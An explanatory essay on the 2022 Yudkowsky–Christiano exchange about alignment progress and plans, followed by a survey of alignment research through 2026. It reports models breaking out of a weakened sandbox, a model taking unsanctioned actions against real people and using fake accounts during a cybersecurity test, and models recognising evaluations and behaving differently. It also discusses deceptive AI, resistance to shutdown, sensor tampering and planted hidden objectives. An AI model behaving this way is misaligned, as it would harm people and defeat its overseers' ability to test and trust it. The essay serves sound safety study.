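# Paul Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin" on alignment research and society's response to AI risk

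## What Yudkowsky claimed and what Christiano disputes

In June 2022 two of the best-known people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, disagreed publicly about whether the field was making progress. On 5 June Eliezer Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives 43 numbered reasons to expect that the first very powerful AI systems will kill everyone. Paul Christiano replied on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Much of the exchange is technical, but the last seven items on Yudkowsky's list, 37 to 43, are about the researchers who try to make AI safe and the society that has mostly left the problem to them. Christiano rejects much of what Yudkowsky says there about research and plans, but shares much of his pessimism about how society will respond.

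Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The reviewer of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, calls him "inarguably the founder of the field" and guesses that most people in it came because of him, directly or indirectly. Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and went to the AI company OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast, he was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded.

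Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a human's or broader. Leading AI companies say openly that they want to build it. MIRI's *The Problem* describes their goal as AI that can do anything a human can, from hard theoretical physics to handling social situations. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. When Yudkowsky calls alignment too hard, he means that even a very low standard is too hard to meet. In the introduction to his list, which MIRI hosts in a revised form, he says he would accept an AGI that did an enormous, useful piece of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people. He does think the problem can be solved in principle, and says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

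We don't yet know how to align a powerful AI, and Yudkowsky argues that we can't learn by trial and error. Item 3 of "AGI Ruin" introduces the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI able to overpower humanity. If alignment fails on that run, he argues, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Scientists normally fail many times before they succeed, and Yudkowsky thinks that with unlimited retries humanity would solve alignment too, in a century or so. Christiano agrees that we have to get the first critical try right, but he thinks we can learn more before it than Yudkowsky claims.

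Items 37 to 43 read like an application to AI of Yudkowsky's older idea of civilizational inadequacy, though they don't use the phrase. This is the claim that society's institutions predictably fail at important problems, even when a better response is available. Yudkowsky developed it at length in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. One of his main examples is the Bank of Japan, whose tight monetary policy he blames for trillions of dollars in lost growth. He says many economists could see the mistake but had no power to fix it and no way to profit from being right.

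### Items 37 to 43

Item 37 is about untested optimism. In the usual story, a bright young scientist takes on a problem that turns out to be really hard, ignores the cynical veterans, fails, and becomes a cynical veteran. Yudkowsky's example of a field without veterans is the 1956 Dartmouth summer project on AI, whose organisers expected a well-chosen group to make a significant advance on problems like language and abstraction in one summer. The cycle is harmless in most fields, but he argues that in AI the first big failure kills everyone, so nobody survives to become a veteran. He concludes that anyone who can see this coming should become a pessimist now.

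Item 38 is the harshest about the field and probably matters most. Yudkowsky says almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed, publish a paper and get funding, because the lethal problems are out of reach. He adds that the field has no "recognition function", meaning it can't tell real progress from apparent progress. He concludes that money won't help, because a billion dollars would mostly buy noise that would drown out what little progress anyone was making elsewhere.

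Yudkowsky claims that alignment research has made no real progress, and that the people who judge its results can't tell real progress from the lack of it. The second claim lets him answer a researcher who offers a result as a counterexample to the first. That doesn't make him wrong, but published papers can't settle the dispute unless both sides first agree on what would count as progress.

In item 39, Yudkowsky says he figured out the dangers of AI "using the null string as input", a programmer's way of saying that nobody prompted him. He has little hope that people who waited for someone else to persuade them can do the work he thinks is needed. He can't say what the ability to notice the dangers unprompted consists of or how to teach it, but he suspects that it has to do with "security mindset", the habit of assuming that a system will fail and looking for how.

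In item 40, Yudkowsky argues that paying proven geniuses from other fields $5 million each won't produce great alignment work, because they proved themselves in fields where feedback is fast and good results are easy to recognize. Neither they nor the funders could tell good alignment work from bad. He concedes that very talented people, especially those in their twenties who have done the reading, have better odds of contributing than a random person. He also has a little more hope for a funding scheme that separates large rewards for good work already done from payments to people who might do some later.

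Yudkowsky annoyed people by claiming, in item 41, that reading the list can't turn anyone into a core alignment researcher, because a core researcher must be able to write it from scratch, unprompted. He was still the one writing the list twenty-one years after he started working on the problem and seven years after the effective altruism movement (people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers) noticed it. He concludes that humanity has "only one gamepiece that can do that". He allows that someone else may have had the knowledge but lacked the writing skills, though he doubts it.

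Another explanation for the silence is that people don't share what they think. In the comments under Christiano's post, one reader mentioned having privately written up a list of disagreements with "AGI Ruin" that made much the same points as Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why the list was private. Other readers told him, some quite angrily, that his condescension made people keep their thoughts to themselves. This shows that people in the field sometimes have a list and don't post it, but it doesn't refute item 41, because a list of objections is easier to write than a list of dangers.

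The last two items are about plans. In item 42, Yudkowsky says that surviving worlds have a written, public plan, and would have had it decades ago. In our world, he says, every candidate plan has gaping holes that he can point out instantly, and most organisations have no plan at all because he hasn't found the time to yell at them personally. In item 43, he says that key people in a surviving world look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to their critics. Half the people who went into string theory in our world went into alignment there. When someone suggests a danger to the whole planet, others respond with a plan for dealing with it or a reason why it won't happen. In our world, they shrug and ask for experimental evidence. He adds that many of those better worlds die anyway, though with more dignity. Nobody has observed a world that survived AGI, so both items rest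 on Yudkowsky's sense of what competence looks like.

### The version on MIRI's website

MIRI's version of the essay ends quite differently. It keeps item 38 nearly whole and a trimmed item 43, without the line about "one tired guy with health problems". It drops items 37 and 39 to 42, including the remarks about the null string, the $5 million geniuses and the single gamepiece. They are replaced by a passage adapted from Yudkowsky's Econlib essay (2016) replying to the economist Bryan Caplan. In it, he complains that people who want to build AGI put less diligence into finding technical flaws than engineers put into double-checking an ordinary bridge.

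The revision slightly softens some of the claims it keeps. Item 38 originally described researchers as avoiding harder work "that they'll fail at", which the revision changes to work they are "likely to fail at". The revision also keeps the statement that surviving worlds have plans, but drops the one about Yudkowsky instantly seeing through every existing plan.

A note at the foot of the page gives 21 May 2025 as the date of the last update and mentions the abridgement without explaining it. The reason may have been a change of audience, though this is only a guess. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) says that it focused mainly on technical research from 2000 until about 2022 and has since focused on warning people about the danger. Newcomers would get little from complaints about colleagues and about how hard it is to replace Yudkowsky. The cuts are not a retraction, since Yudkowsky's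 name is still at the bottom, and he and MIRI chose to keep the claim that "this field is not making real progress" in the public version.

### Where Christiano disagrees

Christiano heads his disagreements "Mostly stated without argument". Some come with a paragraph of reasoning, while others are close to bare assertions. He clearly picks up the wording of particular items in this group three times. He mentions the bright-eyed optimism of item 37 in disagreement 12, discusses surviving worlds and their plans in disagreement 26, and cites item 41 by number in disagreement 27. The other pairings in the table are based on subject.

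| Item | Yudkowsky's claim | Christiano's disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Optimism about alignment is untested, and the test would kill everyone | 12: Yudkowsky's views on how research works aren't grounded in the history of science or in research experience |
| 38 | The field makes no real progress and couldn't recognise it | 11: society has put in very little effort, so we mostly don't know how hard the problem is. 13: Yudkowsky goes from "not easily solved" to "not solvable". 17: his list doesn't engage with the most serious hopes for a solution |
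| 39 and 41 | Few people notice the dangers unprompted, and nobody else could write the list | 27: the list reflects Yudkowsky's own focus and his skills as a writer, and others make more careful arguments elsewhere |
| 40 | Money can't buy the right talent | No direct answer |
| 42 and 43 | There is no plan, and a surviving world would have one | 26: surviving worlds don't have plans of the kind Yudkowsky wants |

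Disagreement 11 comes closest to a reply to item 40. In it, Christiano says that MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. If so, Yudkowsky's long and unsuccessful experience with alignment is weaker evidence about the problem than he thinks. Still, Christiano writes in the same entry that alignment may well be very hard, and that we may well fail even if it turns out to be easy.

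### What Christiano concedes

Christiano's post begins with a list of agreements, and readers who see only the table will misjudge how far apart he and Yudkowsky are. In agreement 4, Christiano says that many projects meant to help with alignment don't make progress on the key difficulties, because people drift towards whatever is tractable and aren't picky about which problem it helps with. He thinks relatively few researchers work effectively on the technical problems that matter most for human survival. This matches item 38 of "AGI Ruin", except that Christiano doesn't accuse people of faking it or claim that nobody can tell good work from bad.

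Christiano also concedes points on item 37. In agreement 9, he says companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force anyone to solve it until it's too late, and the field will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning. He adds in agreement 19 that researchers in other fields tend to choose problems just barely out of reach, whereas people took up alignment because it matters, and nobody has made sure that it's soluble. In agreement 18, he says that no current plan has a particularly high chance of working without a lot of iteration, and that a clearer plan would put us in a much better position if the problem is severe and arrives quickly. Both men therefore think the existing plans are weak, but they disagree about whether a world needs a good plan in advance to survive.

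Christiano comes closest to Yudkowsky on how society will respond to AI risk. He expects no strong consensus about catastrophic risk from AI until AI systems already pose a meaningful risk every year (agreement 2). Even with a consensus, he sees a good chance that the world would respond in a "totally unproductive way", and he calls it wishful thinking to answer a story of doom by saying that we wouldn't let it happen (agreement 3). He thinks a policy of not building powerful AI would take a kind of geopolitical coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were unambiguous and the temptation to defect was much smaller (agreement 12). In 2019 he was 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to the challenge, and COVID lowered his confidence (agreement 13).

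Even here, Christiano is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has more faith in an AI lab gaining overwhelming power and using it to stop everyone else than in ordinary policy work. In disagreement 6, Christiano replies that the policy change needed would be unusual by historical standards, but is still much more likely than survival is by Yudkowsky's estimate. In disagreement 1, he also separates the institutional problem from the scientific one, a distinction he uses throughout the post. He says that because nothing forces developers to solve alignment before they build AGI, the institutional problem is "vastly harder", but the effect on the scientific problem is much smaller.

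Christiano and Yudkowsky also differ greatly in how confident they are of disaster. In a comment soon after the reply appeared, Christiano put the risk of humanity losing control through misaligned AI at "more like 20% than 99.99%", with extinction a bit less likely. The second number is his shorthand for Yudkowsky's view, and a reasonable one, since Yudkowsky writes of AI killing everyone "with probability roughly 1". In April 2023, Christiano gave a more detailed estimate. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% from systems that humans build and 7% from smarter systems that those AIs build later. Counting other ways of going wrong, he put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He asked readers to treat all of these estimates as having half a significant figure.

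The takeover estimates already assume that people try to prevent a takeover. When a reader asked what would happen if nobody made any effort, Christiano put the probability at about 50% instead of 15%, but warned that "no effort" isn't a very well-defined scenario.

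## Arguments about how research succeeds

Christiano's estimates of the risk are very high by most people's standards, but far below Yudkowsky's. The gap seems to come partly from different ideas about how research works. Yudkowsky finds no answer to the problems he can already see, and expects nobody else to find one in time. Christiano expects researchers to learn things that neither of them can foresee. He can't prove that they will, and most of his arguments are reasons to be less sure of failure rather than reasons to expect success.

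### Learning before the first critical try

In disagreement 1 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says Yudkowsky conflates two claims. The first, which both men accept, is that we have to get the first critical try right. The second is that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano says researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, theoretical questions they can't answer, and standards for interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings) that they can't yet meet. With all of these, he argues, they can try ideas and find out whether they work.

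The accusation isn't quite fair. In item 3 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says we can "gather all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems that won't kill us if we get them wrong, but he doubts that the lessons will still hold for stronger ones. His example in item 13 is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. He argues that if we guess this problem appears about halfway through the order in which superintelligence's problems emerge, then around half of them will first appear after AIs have started deceiving people. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the lab, but he says this helps only to the extent that they foresee the problems, manage to produce them, and find solutions that still work on the stronger systems.

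In disagreement 16, Christiano says he doesn't think deception hiding other problems changes the overall odds much. If researchers can't solve deception, everyone dies anyway, and if they can, they'll be able to study the other problems. This leaves out the case where researchers wrongly believe they have solved deception. They would then study the remaining problems in a model that was still misleading them.

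The value of early experiments also depends on how closely the last safe AI resembles the first dangerous one. Christiano expects a close resemblance, because developers train AI continuously as its intelligence rises, and he sees nothing in their methods that requires a big leap (disagreement 9). Yudkowsky expects fast gains, but he also argues that however gradually AIs improve, there is a first time that one of them really could defeat its creators. In item 14, he says that training an AI on toy versions of the choice whether to do so would probably produce patches that fail in a superintelligence.

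One commenter on Christiano's post took a middle position, arguing that even if institutions did everything right and researchers learned all they could from early experiments, that would only prevent the really embarrassing failures. Once AIs were dangerous, fatal surprises could still occasionally occur unless someone had found an exact account of what alignment is. The risk would then depend on how often such surprises occur and how long the dangerous period lasts before AI research assistants solve alignment.

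Humanity's chance of avoiding a fatal surprise depends on both the monthly risk and the length of the dangerous period. If the risk were 2% per month, to use an invented figure, humanity would have an 89% chance of surviving six months but only a 62% chance of surviving two years. Early experiments could lower the monthly risk, which helps Christiano's case, but they would have to lower it a lot if the dangerous period were long.

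### How much MIRI's failures tell us

In item 23 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky reports that MIRI looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that lets people switch it off but doesn't try to make them do it, and never found one. This failure is one reason for his pessimism. Researchers call an AI's willingness to accept correction "corrigibility". In item 24, Yudkowsky calls the attempt to build it into an AGI "lethally unworkable".

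Christiano thinks MIRI's failure is only weak evidence about corrigibility, because he doubts that MIRI could solve most ordinary research problems either (disagreement 11). To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a solution is as likely to exist as not, and MIRI would miss 90% of the solutions that exist. Its failure then raises the chance that there is no solution from 50% to only 53%, because MIRI would very likely have failed even if there were one. If MIRI could find half of the solutions that exist, its failure would raise the chance to 67%. Anyone who treats the failure as strong evidence therefore has to believe that MIRI was quite good at finding solutions.

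Yudkowsky also argues that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He compares training for corrigibility to getting a system that has learned arithmetic to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The training might work on familiar problems and then fail on new ones.

Disagreement 11 doesn't address this argument, but Christiano responds to it in other entries. He calls Yudkowsky's reasoning about such incentives too sloppy to support its conclusions (disagreement 8), and he suggests that animal breeding is a better analogy for training than natural selection (disagreement 18). If breeders selected humans for friendliness and corrigibility, he thinks the results would quite likely stay friendly and corrigible across the current range of human behaviour. He thinks the process might not break down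 until far beyond current human abilities if the smartest friendly humans ran it carefully. Nobody has run this experiment, so both views rest on intuition.

### Yudkowsky's record on science

In disagreement 12, Christiano questions Yudkowsky's grasp of how research works and mentions two of Yudkowsky's predictions. One that is easy to check is his November 2009 prediction that physicists wouldn't find the Higgs boson, the particle that their theory of mass called for. He didn't think that physics had "its act sufficiently together" to predict an undetected field responsible for mass. A user of LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky and Christiano posted their lists, later copied this reason into *Eliezer apparently wrong about higgs boson*.

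According to LessWrong's *bets registry*, Yudkowsky bet a particle physicist $25 at even odds that the 2014 edition of the *Review of Particle Physics* would contain no five-sigma evidence of any Higgs boson. Five sigma is the usual standard for a discovery, and chance alone would produce a signal that strong only about once in 3.5 million tries. The edition did contain such evidence, so Yudkowsky lost.

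The bet was small, but it is relevant because Yudkowsky was judging from outside whether a scientific field was competent, rather than disputing a calculation, and he underrated the physicists. He judges AI safety in the same way in item 38. However, he bet at even odds, which suggests only that he thought the Higgs probably wouldn't be found, and his opponent described the bet as more of a hedge than a sign of belief in the particle. Physics also had decades of experiments to correct its mistakes, and Yudkowsky's complaint about alignment is that it can't get enough of that kind of correction, so he could easily be wrong about physics and right about alignment.

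Christiano's other example is Yudkowsky's view that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. The prediction looks poor now that the leading developers are large companies, though the question is technically open until someone builds AGI.

In the more useful part of his complaint, Christiano says that if the last twenty years really support Yudkowsky's intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to state predictions that systematically beat those of people who don't share them. Christiano offers to predict on any questions Yudkowsky thinks would show this. He also offers to come up with some random questions himself, and thinks Yudkowsky would probably do slightly worse than him on those. He compares the two of them to mathematicians with conflicting hunches about a theorem, who can each have excellent intuition but still have to settle the matter by proof. A commenter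 who had debated Yudkowsky added that if Yudkowsky understood his ideas well enough to be so confident, he wouldn't find them so hard to explain. That goes a bit too far, since experts are often right before they can say why, but nobody else can check an intuition that comes with neither a prediction nor a clear argument.

### Ruling out every approach

Christiano's best argument is probably that a confident pessimist has to know a lot. Someone who is sure of failure has to believe that every approach will fail, including those nobody has thought of yet, while an optimist needs only one to work. In disagreement 13, Christiano says that Yudkowsky often objects to one way of carrying out a project and then gives up on the whole project.

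Christiano's example is the use of interpretability tools in training. In item 27 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky warns that if developers train an AI against a detector of unaligned thoughts, they partly train it to have unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. That's a good objection to the simple version of the idea, but future researchers can choose the details and may find a version that avoids the problem. Christiano wants critics to engage with the strongest existing proposals and ask whether their objections will still seem hard to overcome once people have learned more. He thinks Yudkowsky is suitably open-minded about the ways future AIs might find to cause trouble, but much less open-minded about what future humans might come up with.

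In disagreement 21, Christiano adds that hopes for alignment can be "disjunctive", meaning that only one of them has to come true. His own research is about cases where almost everything works against us, but he thinks a lot of our chance of survival comes from easier worlds.

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers try ten approaches, each with a 5% chance of working. If the approaches are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 40%, much higher than the 5% chance for any single approach.

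Now suppose all ten approaches have to get past the same obstacle. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but they all fail together if nobody can overcome it.

| Chance that researchers can overcome the shared obstacle | Chance that at least one of the ten approaches works |
|---|---|
| 100% (the approaches are independent) | 40% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% |

An obstacle with even odds of stopping everyone lowers the chance of success by only seven percentage points. The disjunctive argument mostly holds unless the shared obstacle is very likely to stop everyone, and Yudkowsky thinks it is. In items 10, 16, 21 and 22, he describes difficulties that aren't specific to any one proposal. Developers have to train an AI in safe conditions and then rely on it to stay aligned in dangerous ones. Training an AI on a goal doesn't reliably produce an AI that pursues that goal, just as evolution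 selected humans for spreading their genes but produced people who mostly care about other things. Contact with reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its bad goals, so he expects its abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. If he's right about all this, he doesn't have to refute each approach separately.

Christiano disputes some of these difficulties, but he agrees with Yudkowsky that many approaches can fail for the same reason. He writes that most known strategies for training an AI to answer questions that humans can't answer "consistently top out" at questions that humans could answer with a lot more computing power, which may not be enough. The two disagree about how likely future researchers are to find a way around this limit, and nobody has a good method for estimating that. Christiano's argument is strong against the claim that doom is nearly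 certain, but much weaker against the claim that it has a 20% or 50% chance.

### Whether success needs a plan

In disagreement 26, Christiano responds to Yudkowsky's demand for a plan by saying that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to know what successful plans look like in the real world. He gives no examples there. When a commenter asked Christiano what the plan was, another suggested that the real question is how detailed a plan must be to count as one. This second commenter said that the Wright brothers' plan for solving flight probably wouldn't have met Yudkowsky's standards, but that it worked.

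The analogy to the Wright brothers depends on disagreement 1. People who build aircraft can crash one, work out why, and build another. Alignment researchers may not need much of a plan if they get enough chances like that before the first critical try, but otherwise the analogy is a poor one.

Christiano conceded that he didn't think anyone had a plan that was likely enough to work and would also survive close criticism or slightly pessimistic assumptions. The commenter had guessed that the plan was to keep fixing the holes and not deploy powerful AGI until they were fixed, but Christiano wouldn't call that a plan either. He said many people hope to build enough agreement about the risk to delay deployment by six months to two years if things look bad, and some have thought about how to delay it for longer.

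Christiano also agrees that the best possible worlds would have many very good plans and extensive analysis of how they would play out. He would give the best of those worlds a very low probability of doom even if alignment were impossible in principle, presumably because people there would notice and not build AGI. This is close to Yudkowsky's picture in item 43, but Christiano denies that a world without such plans is doomed. He guesses that if alignment is hard, what people end up doing won't follow any existing plan very closely, whether it succeeds or fails.

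### Whether anyone else can list the dangers

In disagreement 27, Christiano disputes item 41 of "AGI Ruin". He argues that the post mostly collects points people had made before, so other researchers had no particular reason to write it. As an example of more careful work, he cites ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. By his count, the report describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones on Yudkowsky's list. About half of them overlap with Yudkowsky's, and Christiano thinks the other half are, if anything, more important. He gives ten examples in a footnote.

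One argument is about AIs that tamper with their sensors. Suppose a company trains an AI to guard a vault and scores it by what the camera shows. An AI that can tamper with the camera can get a perfect score even if the vault is empty. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a webcam in item 19 of "AGI Ruin", so the two posts overlap here.

Another argument is about how people judge answers. Suppose trainers reward an AI for answering questions truthfully, and never make a mistake. An AI that understands the world already has a model of how humans judge things. It may be easier to train the AI to use that model than to say what it knows. An AI that predicts human judgments would give the same answers in training as one that tells the truth, but different answers later, on questions that humans get wrong.

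The last of the ten concerns rewarding an AI for answering quickly. Developers might do this in the hope that honesty takes less computation than the alternatives. But the AI may work by first searching for a procedure and then running it. If the search takes up most of the time, the AI saves more by using a procedure that is quick to find, even if it is slow to run, and the reward for speed no longer favours honesty.

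One commenter had skimmed the ELK report without finding a central list of difficulties, and thought one would be valuable. Christiano pointed to his footnote and explained that the report states one central problem at the top, then goes through possible solutions and what goes wrong with each. He wasn't convinced that a list would have been better. Christiano therefore first listed the difficulties in reply to Yudkowsky, which is not quite the unprompted writing that item 41 requires. But ARC published the report before "AGI Ruin" appeared, and finding the difficulties surely matters more than listing them. The reply isn't very comforting, though, because it adds about five more deadly problems to show that Yudkowsky isn't the only person who can find them.

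The reader who had privately written a list of disagreements was blunter about Yudkowsky's standards, and thought nobody else had written "AGI Ruin" because it wasn't especially helpful. The reader also called it insane to expect progress only from people who had noticed the problem by themselves, since nobody asks climate researchers to have discovered climate change independently.

Other commenters offered explanations for the silence. One said that people who think they are still learning may not want to clutter the discussion. Another blamed Yudkowsky's complaint about "noise", saying that people who can't tell whether he means them stop proposing plans. If that's right, he has helped cause the silence he treats as evidence in item 41. Yudkowsky suspected that people feared a bad reception from others as well as from him. Someone else guessed that ordinary reluctance to publish mattered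 more than fear.

### A review of the exchange

In December 2023, a reader published a critical review of Christiano's disagreements, and in a comment under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* sorted their causes into three groups: takeoff speeds (how fast AI goes from useful to overwhelming), attitudes to "prosaic" alignment (aligning the kind of AI that current methods produce), and what sort of argument people should listen to. Takeoff speed matters particularly for disagreement 1, which is about learning from experiments. If takeoff is slow, researchers have longer to experiment on AIs that resemble the dangerous ones, so this disagreement is partly about how AI will develop.

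The reviewer was more sympathetic to theoretical work than Christiano is and mostly criticised him, but agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident. The review's best objection is that things we don't know about should lower our hopes, because a good future is a narrow target. Similarly, if a rocket's designers have overlooked something important, it is much more likely to blow the rocket up than to save fuel. This objection weakens disagreement 13, because researchers who learn more details will find new obstacles as well as new solutions.

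Yudkowsky replied to the review, mainly to object that it had grouped him with people who expect to solve alignment on paper. He doesn't think that will work, and he doesn't think researchers can solve it by adjusting AIs weak enough to be safe and hoping the good behaviour lasts. He wants humanity to back off and make people more intelligent before anyone tries again. He acknowledged, as he had in item 3, that researchers could make some safe attempts on weaker systems, but said the problem would still be impossibly hard.

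## What alignment research has produced since 2022

Item 38 of "AGI Ruin" claims that AI safety researchers avoid the hard problems, that they couldn't recognise real progress, and that extra money would mostly buy noise. The first claim has become harder to defend since 2022, partly because researchers have learned to look for hidden goals inside AI models. The second claim has held up better.

### Looking inside the models

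In disagreement 14 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and mostly ignorant of the state of the field. He agrees that the problem looks hard and that many people are too optimistic about it, but he objects to Yudkowsky's confidence. In item 25 of "AGI Ruin", which MIRI kept in its revision, Yudkowsky says we have no idea what is going on inside AI systems. He says graphs of where a model is focusing its attention don't help answer the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?"

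Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic asked a harmless version of that question in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed automated graders would reward, including things the graders rewarded by mistake, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Four teams who didn't know about the goal then investigated the model, and three identified this goal. The team that failed could only chat with the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

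This is a limited answer to item 25. The researchers had planted the goal, and the training data contained clues to it, so the teams didn't have to rely on the model's internals. A goal that arose by accident might leave no such clues. The experiment also doesn't address item 26, where Yudkowsky argues that catching a medium-strength AI planning to kill us wouldn't tell us how to build a stronger one that isn't planning to.

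By November 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability in its safety tests of new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), describes one of these tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how far the audited model privately treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the evidence links this belief to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2, then Anthropic's newest model, scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

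"No idea" is a poor description of researchers who can produce figures like these, but the figures are hard to check because nobody has a separate record of what the model believed. cheema also complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the belief changes the model's behaviour. Knowing that a model noticed the test and acted on it is much less useful without knowing whether it behaved better or worse.

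### What ARC did after ELK

Christiano's own organisation, ARC, has worked on hard problems. After its report on ELK, it turned to the more basic question of how to reason about a system too complicated to prove anything about. For example, someone who knows only the probabilities of two events can multiply them to estimate the chance that both happen, then revise the estimate on learning that the events are linked. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu looked for a general algorithm for this kind of reasoning. They set out what such an algorithm should do but didn't find one.

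Such an algorithm could be used to estimate the chance of behaviour too rare to show up in tests. Suppose an AI acts against its users once in a billion conversations. Testers who run a million conversations have a 0.1% chance of seeing it, but if the public has a billion conversations a day, it will happen about once a day.

Wu and Hilton of ARC worked on a small version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Some of their methods searched for inputs that made a rare output more likely, then corrected their estimates for having searched. Others extrapolated from the model's internal activity, which is closer to what ARC wants. Both kinds beat random sampling, but the search methods did better, which is awkward for ARC because a deceptive AI might misbehave only on an input that no search would find. ARC's work is a counterexample to the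 idea that researchers only pick problems on which they can appear to succeed, but not a very encouraging one, because by 2024 ARC had defined its problem more precisely than in 2022 without finding much of a solution.

### Better behaviour or better test-taking

Anthropic's tests suggest that Mythos 5.2 behaves much better than Mythos 5 but only slightly better than Opus 5.5, which had the best earlier result. The company ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off environment for running software) and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's "Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior" (November 2026).

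One problem is that models may detect that they are being tested. In tests for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly whenever its suspicion of a test affects what it does, and otherwise breaks the rules as often as Mythos 5 did (39%). If suspicion affects 43% of scenarios, the model would break the rules in about 22% of all scenarios (0.57 × 39%), and suspicion would explain less than half of the improvement. If suspicion affects 96%, that rate would fall to 1.6%, and suspicion could explain all of the improvement. These calculations are illustrations rather than estimates, because the percentages come from different tests and a model can consider that it's in a test without acting on the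 thought. They are consistent with the improvement being mostly real or not real at all.

Experts have already disagreed about a similar case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test. AISI and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. This is very close to what Yudkowsky means by a missing recognition function, because two competent teams couldn't agree on whether an apparent improvement was progress in alignment.

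Bad results are currently easier to interpret than good ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) replayed the July episode in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Nobody can recommend counting good behaviour as evidence of alignment in the same way.

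Anthropic's case that its models are safe has to deal with this problem too. One claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons:

- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes designed to produce bad models
- the way it trained the current ones
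- its alignment assessment of them

Anthropic says each reason shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four independent reasons can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them. But as in the shared-obstacle problem, several of these reasons could fail together if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, which it lists as a limitation.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect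 a higher risk. The review was fairly light and covered a single document, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it made no redactions. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, much of our current safety comes from limits on the models' capabilities that won't last.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the risk that a more powerful AI would work against human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but she says it's hard to tell whether training taught the models to game the benchmarks. She worries that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science is ready.

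Progress is easier to recognise when people can test a system by attacking it. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers could still break every system they tested. Jailbreaks let users misuse an AI, so resistance to them is little evidence of what an AI would do on its own initiative.

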